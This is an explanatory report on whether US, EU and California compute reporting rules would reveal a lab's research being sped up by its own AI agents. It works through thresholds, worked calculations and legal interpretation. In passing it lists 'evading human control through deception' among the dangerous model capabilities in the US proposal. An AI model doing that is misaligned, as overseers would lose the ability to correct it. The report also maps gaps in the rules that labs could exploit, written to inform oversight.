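# Would government compute reporting rules reveal internal acceleration at an AI lab?

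## What is internal acceleration, and what do compute rules count?

Compute reporting rules require a company to tell a government about an AI model, a computing cluster or a cloud customer once the computing power involved passes a set amount. The first came in a US executive order on AI in October 2023. The European Union followed in 2024 with its AI Act, and California in 2025 with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). Lawmakers wrote these rules to find powerful models that might endanger the public.

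Over the same years, the companies that build such models, usually called labs, began using their own AI systems to write code, run experiments and do other parts of AI research. If this sharply sped up a lab's progress, a government might well want to know, and the compute rules are one of the few ways it could find out. Whether the rules would reveal the speedup depends on what they count and on how the lab uses its chips.

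### Three uses of a lab's chips

Engineers and lawmakers both measure computing work in operations. An operation is a single arithmetic step by a chip, such as an addition or a multiplication, and is usually abbreviated FLOP, for floating-point operation. A chip's speed is measured in operations per second, written FLOP/s or OP/s. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the number of operations to the distance a car has travelled, which makes operations per second the car's speed.

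A lab uses its computing operations for training runs, experiments and inference. A training run uses data to adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. For a large language model, the main run is pre-training on a vast body of text, and rounds of fine-tuning follow. Experiments are trials whose results guide later training. For example, a team might train twenty small models, each with different settings, then record the results and delete the models. Inference is running a trained model to get output, for customers or for the lab's own staff.

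Many experiments are small training runs, so they are easy to confuse with the run that produces a product. The difference is that an experiment's operations don't go into a final model. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, estimates of "training compute" usually cover only the final pre-training run, leaving out the test runs before it and the fine-tuning after it. They also leave out inference. A single request to a model takes far fewer operations than a training run, but all the requests to a widely used model can together take several orders of magnitude more.

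AI agents that do research use compute for both experiments and inference. An agent is a model set up to carry out a task over many steps with software tools. Suppose a lab asks one to find a better training method. The agent reads earlier results, codes a change, starts a small trial, checks the outcome and decides what to try next. The trial is an experiment, and the rest of the agent's work is inference. A thousand such agents could use an enormous number of operations in a month without the lab starting a single training run of the size that lawmakers had in mind.

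### Internal deployment and internal acceleration

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own AI system inside the company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines it more narrowly, as making a system available only to its developer. The wider definition is more useful for judging research speed, because a model can speed up a lab's research just as well when the lab also sells it.

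Stix and colleagues expect the most advanced systems to exist first inside the companies that build them. They stress that labs have an economic motive to automate AI research, because researchers are their scarcest and most valuable labour and a lab that automates their work can use the advantage to get further ahead. A system used inside a company can also do different things from a customer's copy. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), an internal system may call on other AI systems, change the code they depend on and launch training runs that alter future systems, while governments and the public see little of this.

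Internal acceleration is a marked increase in the pace of a lab's AI progress, caused by its own AI systems doing or speeding up the research. Internal deployment does not guarantee it. For example, programmers might write code twice as fast with an AI assistant but spend the saved hours waiting for experiments to finish, so the lab's progress would hardly change.

Fast progress doesn't prove acceleration either, since a lab can also achieve it by buying more compute. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, so a lab that quadruples its largest training run every year is only keeping to the trend. Methods improve too. Research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found that algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of training compute yields, doubled about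 every nine months, or grew roughly 2.5-fold a year. The two rates multiply, so a typical lab gains about as much in a year as it would from ten times the compute with unchanged methods.

Suppose two labs both beat this pace. At the first, AI agents find improvements twice as fast as people used to, so efficiency doubles every four and a half months, which is about 6.3-fold a year. Its training runs still grow fourfold, so the combined gain is about 25-fold. The second lab gets no such help but raises enough money to make its training runs ten times larger, and its gain is also about 25-fold. A government that saw only the operation counts would notice the larger training runs at the second lab but would see nothing unusual at the first, where AI had sped up the research.

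In practice, acceleration would be harder to separate from increased spending. AI agents need chips to run on, and a lab with more chips can run more experiments whether people or agents design them. Distinguishing the two therefore requires some evidence of how the research was done, in addition to how large the models became.

### Why lawmakers chose training compute

A lab can estimate the number of operations in a training run before it begins, because it has to plan how many chips it will use and for how long. A law aimed at dangerous models could in principle identify them by their abilities instead, but no one can test a model until it has been built. Heim and Koessler compare training compute with capability tests, risk estimates and numbers of users. Some of these alternatives would be better guides to risk, but they are harder to measure or come too late to serve as a first filter.

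Training compute also roughly tracks capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, in which a model's loss, a measure of the error in its predictions, falls fairly smoothly as the number of operations used in training rises. Practical abilities improve too, though with jumps. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, and performance rose suddenly at around 2 × 10^22 operations. According to *AI scaling*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, more compute, power and data have consistently led to better performance.

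Compute thresholds also had administrative advantages. Very large training runs cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. A lab that cuts its compute to stay under the threshold generally gets a weaker model, which discourages evasion. An outside party, such as a cloud company, can confirm how much compute a lab used without learning the lab's methods.

Heim and Koessler call training compute an imperfect proxy for risk and want regulators to use it only as an initial filter, followed by closer tests. As algorithmic efficiency rises, a model below the threshold can do what once took a model above it. Improvements made after pre-training can also raise capability as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, while using little compute themselves. Thresholds also become outdated as ordinary models exceed them. In *AI model providers'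 outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably cross the EU's threshold within months and that the European Commission had not committed to changing it.

The arguments for using training compute are about which models deserve a closer look, and a rough ranking by size is very useful for deciding that. Hardly any of them apply to measuring how fast a lab's research is moving.

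Laws also differ in which compute they count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because scaling laws are based on it and fine-tuning used little compute by comparison when they wrote. Most legislators chose to count more. The EU includes fine-tuning and the compute used to generate synthetic training data. California includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to the model, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A model's cumulative training compute is the total that a law counts toward that model.

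### Two ways to estimate it

Someone who knows a model's design can estimate the operations from the model and its data:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) processed in training, counting repeats. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the group fills gaps in its database, explains the factor of six. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to change each parameter, takes about four more.

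Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 3 × 10^25, operations. That is three times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and 30% of California's threshold of 10^26. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N is the number of parameters used per token.

The other method starts from the hardware:

C = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

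A chip's peak speed is the maximum speed listed in its maker's documentation. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that chips achieve in practice, which is below 100% because they spend part of their time waiting for memory or for data from other chips. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs. Heim and Koessler use the example of an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip with a peak speed of 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one A100 at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At 40% utilisation it performs about 7.5 × 10^19, and 20,000 of these chips would need about 20 weeks to perform the 3 × 10^25 operations in the first example.

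The same formula links the model thresholds to the cluster thresholds, which are set in operations per second. A cluster with a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second, the figure in the US order, would take a little under twelve days to reach 10^26 operations at full speed, and about a month at 40% of that speed.

The two methods have different weaknesses for detecting internal acceleration. The first applies only to training and requires facts about the model that a lab may keep secret. The hardware method covers anything chips do, but it can't distinguish between uses. A cloud company can work out how many operations a customer's rented chips performed, but that total doesn't show whether they trained one large model, ran ten thousand experiments or ran a fleet of research agents.

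Outsiders who have neither set of facts can badly misjudge compute. Epoch AI considers its best-documented estimates accurate to within a factor of three, but its most speculative ones, including its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, accurate only to within a factor of about 31. The EU and California thresholds differ by only a factor of ten.

### Four tests for a reporting rule

Whether a given rule would reveal internal acceleration turns on four questions.

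1. Does the activity trigger a duty? A lab might run research agents for months on experiments that each stay far below any threshold. If the law attaches no duty to that work, the lab has nothing to file about it. A large training run might still oblige the lab to file, and that filing could mention the agents.

2. Does the filing contain anything that would show acceleration? A count of operations gives the size of a model. It cannot separate the two imaginary labs above, because the difference between them lies in who or what did the research.

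3. Does it arrive in time? A report is useful if the government can act on it before the lab has used its current system to build the next one. Deadlines vary: the text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page allows two weeks, while a 2024 US proposal called for quarterly notices. At a lab that has doubled its pace, one quarter holds six months of what used to be normal progress.

4. Can the recipient check it? Chips, electricity and cloud bills leave traces outside a lab, so an official with access to them can test a claim about total computing. A claim about how much of the research AI agents did leaves far fewer. Legal powers matter here as well, and the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself since August 2026, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports.

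### The rules at a glance

President Trump revoked the US order, Executive Order 14110, when he took office in January 2025. The text printed in the Federal Register (2023) includes its thresholds. The order led to two proposals from the Commerce Department. One, in the Federal Register (2024), covers AI developers and cluster owners. The other, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), is a know-your-customer (KYC) rule that would require cloud companies to identify their customers. It also draws on a 2021 order. The EU dates come from the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), and the California date comes from Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Other US states have laws similar to California's.

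| Rule | Threshold | Trigger | Recipient | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110: models | More than 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Developing such a model, or intending to | Federal government, through the Commerce Department | Revoked |
| US Executive Order 14110: clusters | 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre | Acquiring, developing or possessing such a cluster | Federal government, through the Commerce Department | Revoked |
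| US reporting proposal, September 2024 | More than 10^26 operations in a training run, or a cluster above 10^20 operations per second | Carrying out such a run or acquiring such a cluster, or planning to within six months | Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce Department | Proposal; the order behind it is revoked |
| US cloud customer proposal, January 2024 | Left for the Secretary of Commerce to set | A foreign customer trains a large AI model on a US cloud service | Commerce Department, from the cloud company | Proposal; the 2023 order behind its training reports is revoked |
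| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations of cumulative training compute | A model passes the threshold, or the provider learns that it will | European Commission | In force; duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, including later modifications | Developing a model above the threshold | California Office of Emergency Services; some documents go to the public | In force since January 2026 |

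## What would the 2023 US executive order have told the government?

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting reports from AI developers and the owners of large computing clusters. The department sent some companies a mandatory survey in January 2024 and proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports that September. President Trump revoked the order before the permanent system began, so companies only had to answer the survey. The proposal is the best guide to what officials would have learned.

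### What the order required

The order's text in the Federal Register placed one duty on companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term covers a broadly trained, general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that is good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to be good at them. The proposed rule's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks and evading human control through deception, and did not include speeding up AI research.

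These companies had to report, on an ongoing basis, on three topics:

- their current and planned training activities, and how they protected them
- who owned and held the model's weights (its parameters), and how they protected those
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour

Until the government's standards agency issued guidance on testing, companies had to report the results of any tests of whether a model could help make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. The order didn't require tests of how well a model could do AI research.

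Cluster owners separately had to report each cluster's existence, location and computing power. The order's thresholds were provisional, and the Commerce Department was supposed to update them regularly. The threshold for models applied to the total computing power used in training, however many runs that took.

On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent its survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. According to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), the government wanted key information about some of the most sensitive projects inside AI companies, along with their safety testing. The White House also announced that month that the department was already requiring reports on powerful models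 and large clusters. Another law firm, Mayer Brown (2024), concluded that this apparently referred to the survey. The Bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) later described the survey as a pilot.

### The proposed quarterly notices

The Bureau published its proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024. A company would have had to email the Bureau each quarter if it was doing either of two things, or planned to within six months:

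- conducting any AI training run that uses more than 10^26 operations
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with networking faster than 300 gigabits per second between its machines and a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second for AI training

The order's provisional test for clusters set a networking threshold of 100 gigabits per second and required all the machines to be in one data centre. The proposal dropped the single-site condition, which matters for training spread across several sites.

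The rule would have covered US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. But the Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, because almost no model in use had taken 10^26 operations to train. It expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours for each of 15 companies, which is roughly eight weeks of one person's work.

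Notices would have been due on the 15th of January, April, July and October. Each would have covered plans for the next six months, so the April notice would have covered plans up to 15 October. The Bureau would then have sent the company questions. The company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. A company that no longer had anything to report would still have had to confirm this for seven more quarters.

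The proposal defined training broadly, as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". This included pre-training and fine-tuning, with no exception for experiments or for models that a lab never meant to release. A trial run of 2 × 10^26 operations would have counted even if the lab deleted the model the next day, but inference by research agents would not have counted.

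However, the threshold applied to each training run separately. Suppose a lab's agents run 1,000 experiments of 10^24 operations each. Together these would use 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold, but none would have required a notice because each would use only a hundredth of the threshold.

The same wording left a gap for ordinary models. If a lab used 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 5 × 10^25 for later reinforcement learning, the total of 1.2 × 10^26 would have exceeded the order's threshold for a model. Under the proposed rule, the lab's duty to report would have depended on whether officials treated the two stages as one run or two.

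### How large is a threshold cluster?

The cluster duty is the more promising one for detecting internal acceleration, since it applies whatever the chips are doing. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip when the Bureau wrote the rule, has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second at 16-bit precision, meaning that it stores each number in 16 bits. The number of chips in a threshold cluster is therefore:

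10^20 ÷ (9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000

This calculation uses the chip's speed "without sparsity", as the rule required. Sparsity lets a chip skip some multiplications by zero, and chip makers often advertise a peak speed twice as high with it switched on. The rule didn't specify a numerical precision, though. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so about 50,500 chips would be enough at that precision.

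At 40% utilisation, or 4 × 10^19 operations per second, the time such a cluster needs for a threshold-size training run is:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

In a 91-day quarter, the cluster could perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations, enough for three training runs of 10^26 operations each or about 3,100 experiments of 10^23 operations each. The lab's notice that it had acquired the cluster would have been the same whether it used the cluster for the training runs or the experiments.

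A change in how a lab used its cluster would not have required a new notice either. The order covered anyone who possessed a large cluster, but the proposed regulation referred to "coming into possession" of one. Under a literal reading of that phrase, a lab that had already reported its cluster could have moved every chip from serving customers to running research agents without filing a new report on the cluster.

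### What a notice would have shown

A frontier lab needs large clusters and large training runs, so it would probably have had to file a notice, but the notice did not have to contain much. The company had to identify the activity that passed a threshold. The proposed text did not require it to state the number of operations, describe its methods or explain who was doing the research.

Suppose a lab does a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations every quarter. In January its staff design nearly all the experiments. By October AI agents design most of them, and each new model is a much bigger improvement than the last. The lab's four notices would have been almost identical, since each would have been for a run above 10^26 operations. The Bureau also planned to let companies with no changes since their last report file a simple notification saying so. A competitor whose runs grew tenfold over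 the same year could also have filed four similar notices, so the notices alone would not have revealed growth in computing either.

The six-month look-ahead would have given officials good warning of training runs that a lab planned well in advance. A run planned for late September would have appeared in the April notice, more than five months before it began. Runs that a lab decided on at short notice would have been harder to catch. If a lab had decided on 16 April to start a threshold-size run in May, its next notice wouldn't have been due until 15 July, by which time a threshold cluster could have finished the run. If the Bureau had sent its questions that day, the answers would have been due on 14 August, 120 days after the decision.

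A lab whose research was accelerating would be more likely to make such decisions, because it would want a new run sooner than it had planned. Anthropic asked the Bureau to make the notices twice-yearly and allow more time for answers, which would have lengthened the worst-case delay to more than seven months.

### What officials could have asked

After the notice, the Bureau could have asked follow-up questions that went much further. These had to address the order's three topics and a fourth, which included "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security", but they could go beyond those topics because they "may not be limited to" them. In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2024) argued that this would give the Bureau extremely broad and flexible powers to gather information.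 On that reading, officials could have asked a lab how many AI agents it ran, how much computing they used and what share of its experiments the agents designed.

The fourth topic had a slightly uncertain basis, because the Bureau attributed it to section 4.2 but the order itself lists only three topics. Officials might not have needed it, though, because the first topic covered any activities "related to training, developing, or producing" a dual-use foundation model. A lab that has agents work out how to train its next model is clearly doing something related to developing it. Questions about research would not have been unusual, since most of the Bureau's industry surveys already ask about research and development, employment and investment, according to the proposed rule.

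So the Bureau would probably have had the power to find out about internal acceleration, but it would have had to think of asking. Its published reasons for wanting the information were to learn whether the defence industry could obtain enough capable models, whether those models were reliable and secure against attack, and whether adversaries could misuse them. It did not mention the speed of research inside labs. OpenAI asked it to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security. Standard questions could have helped if they had covered agents' share of research computing, because asking about it every quarter would have produced a trend. If they had left it out, standardization would have made the omission harder to correct.

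Officials would also have had strong powers to check the answers. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct industry to support national defence. Section 705 of the act authorises the government to demand reports, issue subpoenas, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. Bullock notes that companies could have faced civil and criminal penalties for failing to comply with the rule.

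The proposal did not include routine inspections, so the Bureau would have depended mainly on what companies told it. To check a claim about AI agents, it would have needed the lab's internal logs. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the think tank IAPS, proposed a voluntary route for individual employees and third parties to report to the Bureau. That would have given officials a second source on how a lab was using its own models, and possibly a reason to ask for the logs.

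Critics doubted that the Act allowed any of this. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, argued that the government should not use an emergency law in ordinary times for purposes with no direct link to defence production. The Bureau had mostly used section 705 for one-off studies of particular industries, including one of AI in 1994, whereas the new reports would have continued indefinitely.

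Bullock thinks the objections are reasonable policy arguments but weak legal ones. Congress has widened the Act's definition of national defence to include critical infrastructure and energy, and presidents of both parties have used the Act well outside military production, for instance to supply California with natural gas during its 2000–2001 energy crisis. Section 705 expressly allows studies of the capabilities of US industry, so a question about internal acceleration would arguably have fitted it better than many other questions. The leading labs that commented on the proposal did not object to mandatory reporting in principle, which made a lawsuit less likely.

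### The revocation and what remains

Soon after the proposal appeared, Egan, Simon and colleagues predicted in a law firm's client note, *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty*, that the Bureau would move quickly to implement it. Bullock also expected the Bureau to adopt some version of it, unless the next administration changed course.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his administration, through Executive Order 14148, which he later reported to Congress in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Three days later, he signed the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order. It also directed agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of promoting American dominance in AI. If an agency couldn't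 do this immediately, officials had to grant every exemption the law allowed until it could.

The proposed rule never took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as neither enacted nor finalised. The Bureau does not appear to have formally withdrawn the rule, but it imposes no duties while it remains a proposal.

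It is less clear what happened to the survey answers. Neither of Trump's orders mentions them, and the government does not appear to have published any. The Defense Production Act prohibits it from disclosing such information unless the president decides that keeping it secret would harm national defence. Officials may still have a record of what a few labs were doing in early 2024, but it would be of little use for measuring acceleration without later answers for comparison.

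No federal rule now requires a lab to report its training compute or its clusters. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the federal approach relies largely on voluntary cooperation. An order that Trump signed in June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to examine certain new models before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order selects models by their cyber capabilities and ties the review to release, so a lab could use a model in its own research for months before the order called for a review.

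The government could still revive the survey without a new law if section 705 remains in force. In February, the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) gave the Act's expiry date as 30 September, with exceptions for certain provisions. *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) reported in October that Trump was still using the Act after that date. The Bureau also still surveys industry. In November, it and the Department of War announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing organisations on obstacles to industrial 3D printing, according to Newsroom America. The Bureau could use a similar survey to ask a dozen AI labs how much of their research AI systems now do.

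## Does the EU AI Act's notification duty reach work inside a lab?

The EU AI Act's notification duty is in force and can apply before a lab begins training. Its compute threshold is a tenth of the one the revoked US order set for models. A notice must state the amount of compute, which the proposed US notices did not require. But each notice covers one model, not the lab's research as a whole, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that a lab keeps for its own use.

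### The duty to notify

Article 51 of the Act sets out when a general-purpose model counts as having "systemic risk", meaning it is advanced enough to cause harm on a large scale. A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, designates it as equivalent. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations.

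Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks, once the model passes the 10^25 threshold or the provider learns that it will. A provider is a company that develops a model and places it on the market under its own name. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should estimate total training compute before the main pre-training run begins and notify if the estimate is above the threshold. A provider with a lower estimate must track its compute and notify later if the total looks likely to pass the threshold.

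The early estimate matters because a modern cluster passes the EU threshold quickly. A cluster at the threshold in the US proposal would need about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, so it would reach the EU's 10^25 in just under three days. If a provider waited until then and took the full two weeks to notify, its notice would arrive about 17 days into the run, after nearly 6 × 10^25 operations. A notice based on the planned compute could arrive before the run began.

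The notice has to give the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how the provider made the estimate. The Commission accepts a 30% margin of error. For a model reported at 3.0 × 10^26 operations, that is 9 × 10^25 either way, or nine times the 10^25 threshold. Officials who compared a lab's notices over several years could see how fast its training runs were growing, but not who or what had done the research behind them.

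A provider can argue in its notice that its model does not belong in the class despite passing the threshold. The Commission then expects actual or forecast benchmark results, and strongly advises adding details such as the model's design, size and training techniques. So the most informative notices will tend to come from companies arguing that their models are not at the frontier, which a leading lab has little reason to argue.

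The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission bases its enforcement on them, and has promised to review them as technology and practice change. In April 2026, its Q&A page on the guidelines still described the July 2025 version.

### What a lab has to count

Under the guidelines' general rule, a provider should count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". An operation counts the same at any numerical precision, so switching to faster 8-bit arithmetic does not lower the total. The Commission gives examples of what a provider must count and what it may leave out.

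| Computing | Must the lab count it? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic (AI-made) training data that is not public, including samples the lab discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose parameters the lab merges into this one or uses as its starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
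| Evaluations and red-team tests | No |
| Training a parent model from which the lab distils this one, meaning that the new model learns from the parent's outputs | No |
| Training reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, and other auxiliary models | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |
| Research that improves the model "only through lessons learnt by humans" | No |

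Under the rule on synthetic data, a lab that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100. The total could therefore include some of the compute used by research agents. A lab might train its next model on records of what its agents wrote while doing research, and those records would be non-public synthetic data.

The effect on the reported figure might still be small. Imagine 10,000 agents that each write 50 tokens a second, running on a model that uses 200 billion parameters per token. At two operations per parameter, writing takes:

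10,000 × 50 × 2 × (2 × 10^11) = 2 × 10^17 operations per second

Over a 91-day quarter, that comes to about 1.6 × 10^24 operations. Adding this to a training run of 3.0 × 10^26 operations would not change the total once the lab rounded it to two significant figures.

### When agents learn the lessons

The last exclusion in the table matters most for internal acceleration. The Commission's examples are exploratory projects that lead to more efficient training techniques, and failed synthetic-data experiments whose results the lab discards. The reasoning is easy to follow if people do the research. Suppose a researcher runs fifty small trials and uses the best settings in the main run. The trials affect the final model only through what the researcher learned, so the lab need not count them.

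An AI agent could do the same job by running the fifty trials, comparing the results and writing the best settings into the training code, which the lab then uses. No human would have learned anything, so on a literal reading the trials would fall outside the exclusion. The general rule would apply instead, because the trials contributed to the model's capabilities, as the agent's own inference arguably did too.

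A lab could answer that the Commission was separating compute that enters a model through its data or parameters from compute that only produces knowledge, whoever holds it. The list of exclusions gives only examples, so the lab could argue that agent-run trials are excluded too. It could also point out that one experiment may improve five later models, and that the guidelines have no rule for dividing the experiment's operations among them.

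The literal reading fits the words better, since the Commission could have written just "lessons learnt". But a lab could easily get around it. If a researcher reads a two-page summary of the agent's results and approves the change, the lab can say that a human learned the lesson. An official could reply that the agent had already acted on the results, so they did not reach the model "only" through the human. Much of the research that staff and agents now do together would be open to this dispute.

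The two readings can produce different totals for the same amount of compute. Suppose a lab uses 10^26 operations on experiments and 2 × 10^26 on the model itself. While people run the experiments, it reports 2.0 × 10^26 under either reading. Once agents run them, under the literal reading it must report 3.0 × 10^26, although its chips have done no more work. The increase would result directly from AI taking over research, and the lab would have to explain it when describing its estimate. Under the other reading, the lab still reports 2.0 × 10^26, so its report doesn't show the change.

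The guidelines do not address agent-run research. The Commission has said its list of exclusions may change as technology evolves, so it could settle this by amending one line.

### One model, one notice

Labs can improve a model for months after pre-training. Under the Commission's guidelines, this work does not create a new model. A model's life begins with the large pre-training run that builds its general abilities, and it includes everything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release.

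Requiring only one notice per model suits the Act's safety duties, which continue for as long as the model does, but it makes the notices a poor measure of progress. A lab might notify the Commission in January of a model that will take 2 × 10^26 operations to train. From March, the lab's AI agents devise a better method of reinforcement learning every few weeks, and by October the model is far more capable. The lab owes no second notice under Article 52, because it has already reported that the model would pass the threshold.

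A lab would send its next notice with its next large pre-training run. If it began to get most of its improvement from post-training, it could therefore send fewer notices while progressing faster. A smaller model distilled from the original model might never require a notice, since the compute used to train the original need not count toward the threshold.

Other records would change during those months, because the provider must keep its technical documentation up to date. If asked, it must give this documentation to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models. According to the Commission, the documentation covers the model's design, training process, computing resources and energy use. Comparing the January and October versions could reveal a lot about how the lab had improved the model, but the AI Office would have to ask for both.

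The broad definition of a model also helps regulators. A lab may sell one version of a model and give its own research agents a stronger version built from the same pre-training run. Under the guidelines these are one model, so the provider's duty to assess and reduce risks extends to the stronger version. The law is harder to apply to a model from a separate pre-training run that the lab never offers to anyone, or has not offered yet. Labs commonly use models internally before releasing them. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 in internal use for six months before its release.

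### Models that a lab never releases

The Act does not mention internal deployment by name. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal memorandum from Apollo Research, calls it an open question whether the Act covers internal deployment. He sets out the arguments on both sides and concludes that the Act plausibly covers most of it.

His arguments rely on the difference between an AI model and an AI system. A system is a model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it act. Article 2(1) sets the Act's scope, and Pistillo finds four ways in which it could include an internal system:

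- The Act applies to providers "putting into service" a system, and its definition of that phrase includes supplying one for the provider's own use in the Union.
- It applies to providers placing a system on the market, which could include making it available for use in the provider's own business. Pistillo admits that this stretches the ordinary meaning of the words.
- It applies to deployers located in the Union, and a deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority. A US lab's staff in a European office could qualify.
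- It applies to companies outside the Union if people inside it use a system's output. Agents in California might devise a training method that the lab's engineers in Europe then use.

Each of these requires some connection with the Union, and Pistillo notes that it is unclear how courts would interpret "in the Union" and "on the Union market". A US lab that kept its research agents and their results away from its European offices would have a much stronger case that the Act does not apply.

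A more serious difficulty for the notification duty is that, on a plain reading, a lab owes no notice of a model it never offers to anyone. Article 2(1) covers systems that a provider puts into service, but it covers general-purpose models only when a provider places them on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

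Pistillo's main reply comes from recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles. Under it, a model should count as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A research agent needs tools, code and access to chips, so a lab has to build its model into a system before the model can do much research. Pistillo adds that, on the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but exempt the most capable ones.

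But recital 97 also contains an exception that weakens his reply. The obligations for models do not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Based on this exception, the Commission's guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if the company uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to third parties.

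So the dispute may depend on whether AI research is essential to a lab's products. A lab could say that it would manage without agents that only tidy up code, but that claim would be hard to defend if agents designed most of the training methods behind its next commercial model. Under this test, the case for coverage grows stronger as a lab automates more of its research, which would help a regulator trying to detect acceleration. But the lab, which would hold the evidence, would also be the first to judge whether it met the test.

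Pistillo's reading of recital 97 is also open to challenge because recitals can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it. He relies on this principle to reject a broad research exemption that someone might read into recital 109, and a lab could use it against his reading of recital 97.

Two research exemptions could also limit the duty's reach. One of them, Article 2(6), excludes from the Act any system or model that a company specifically develops and puts into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. A lab might say that this exactly describes an automated AI researcher. Pistillo argues that the words "specifically" and "sole" make the exemption narrow, and that recital 25 contrasts scientific research with research aimed at products.

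He draws the boundary by analogy with the EU's chemicals regulation, which distinguishes small-scale experiments under controlled conditions from work to develop a product or improve its manufacture. Training a small model to study deception would be scientific, while finding ways to use a lab's chips more efficiently would be product-oriented. Most research that speeds up a lab's progress would then fall outside the exemption.

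The analogy has limits, and Pistillo points out some of them. Scientific projects can be enormous, as at the CERN particle physics laboratory, and under the EU's data protection law, science broadly includes privately funded research and technological development. Purpose is also hard to determine. An agent might discover a general principle of learning that the lab both publishes as science and builds into its next product.

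Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model or system before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo interprets the exemption as ending when the lab first deploys the model, even internally. A lab could argue that everything it does before public release is development. The Act does not specify which activities the exemption covers.

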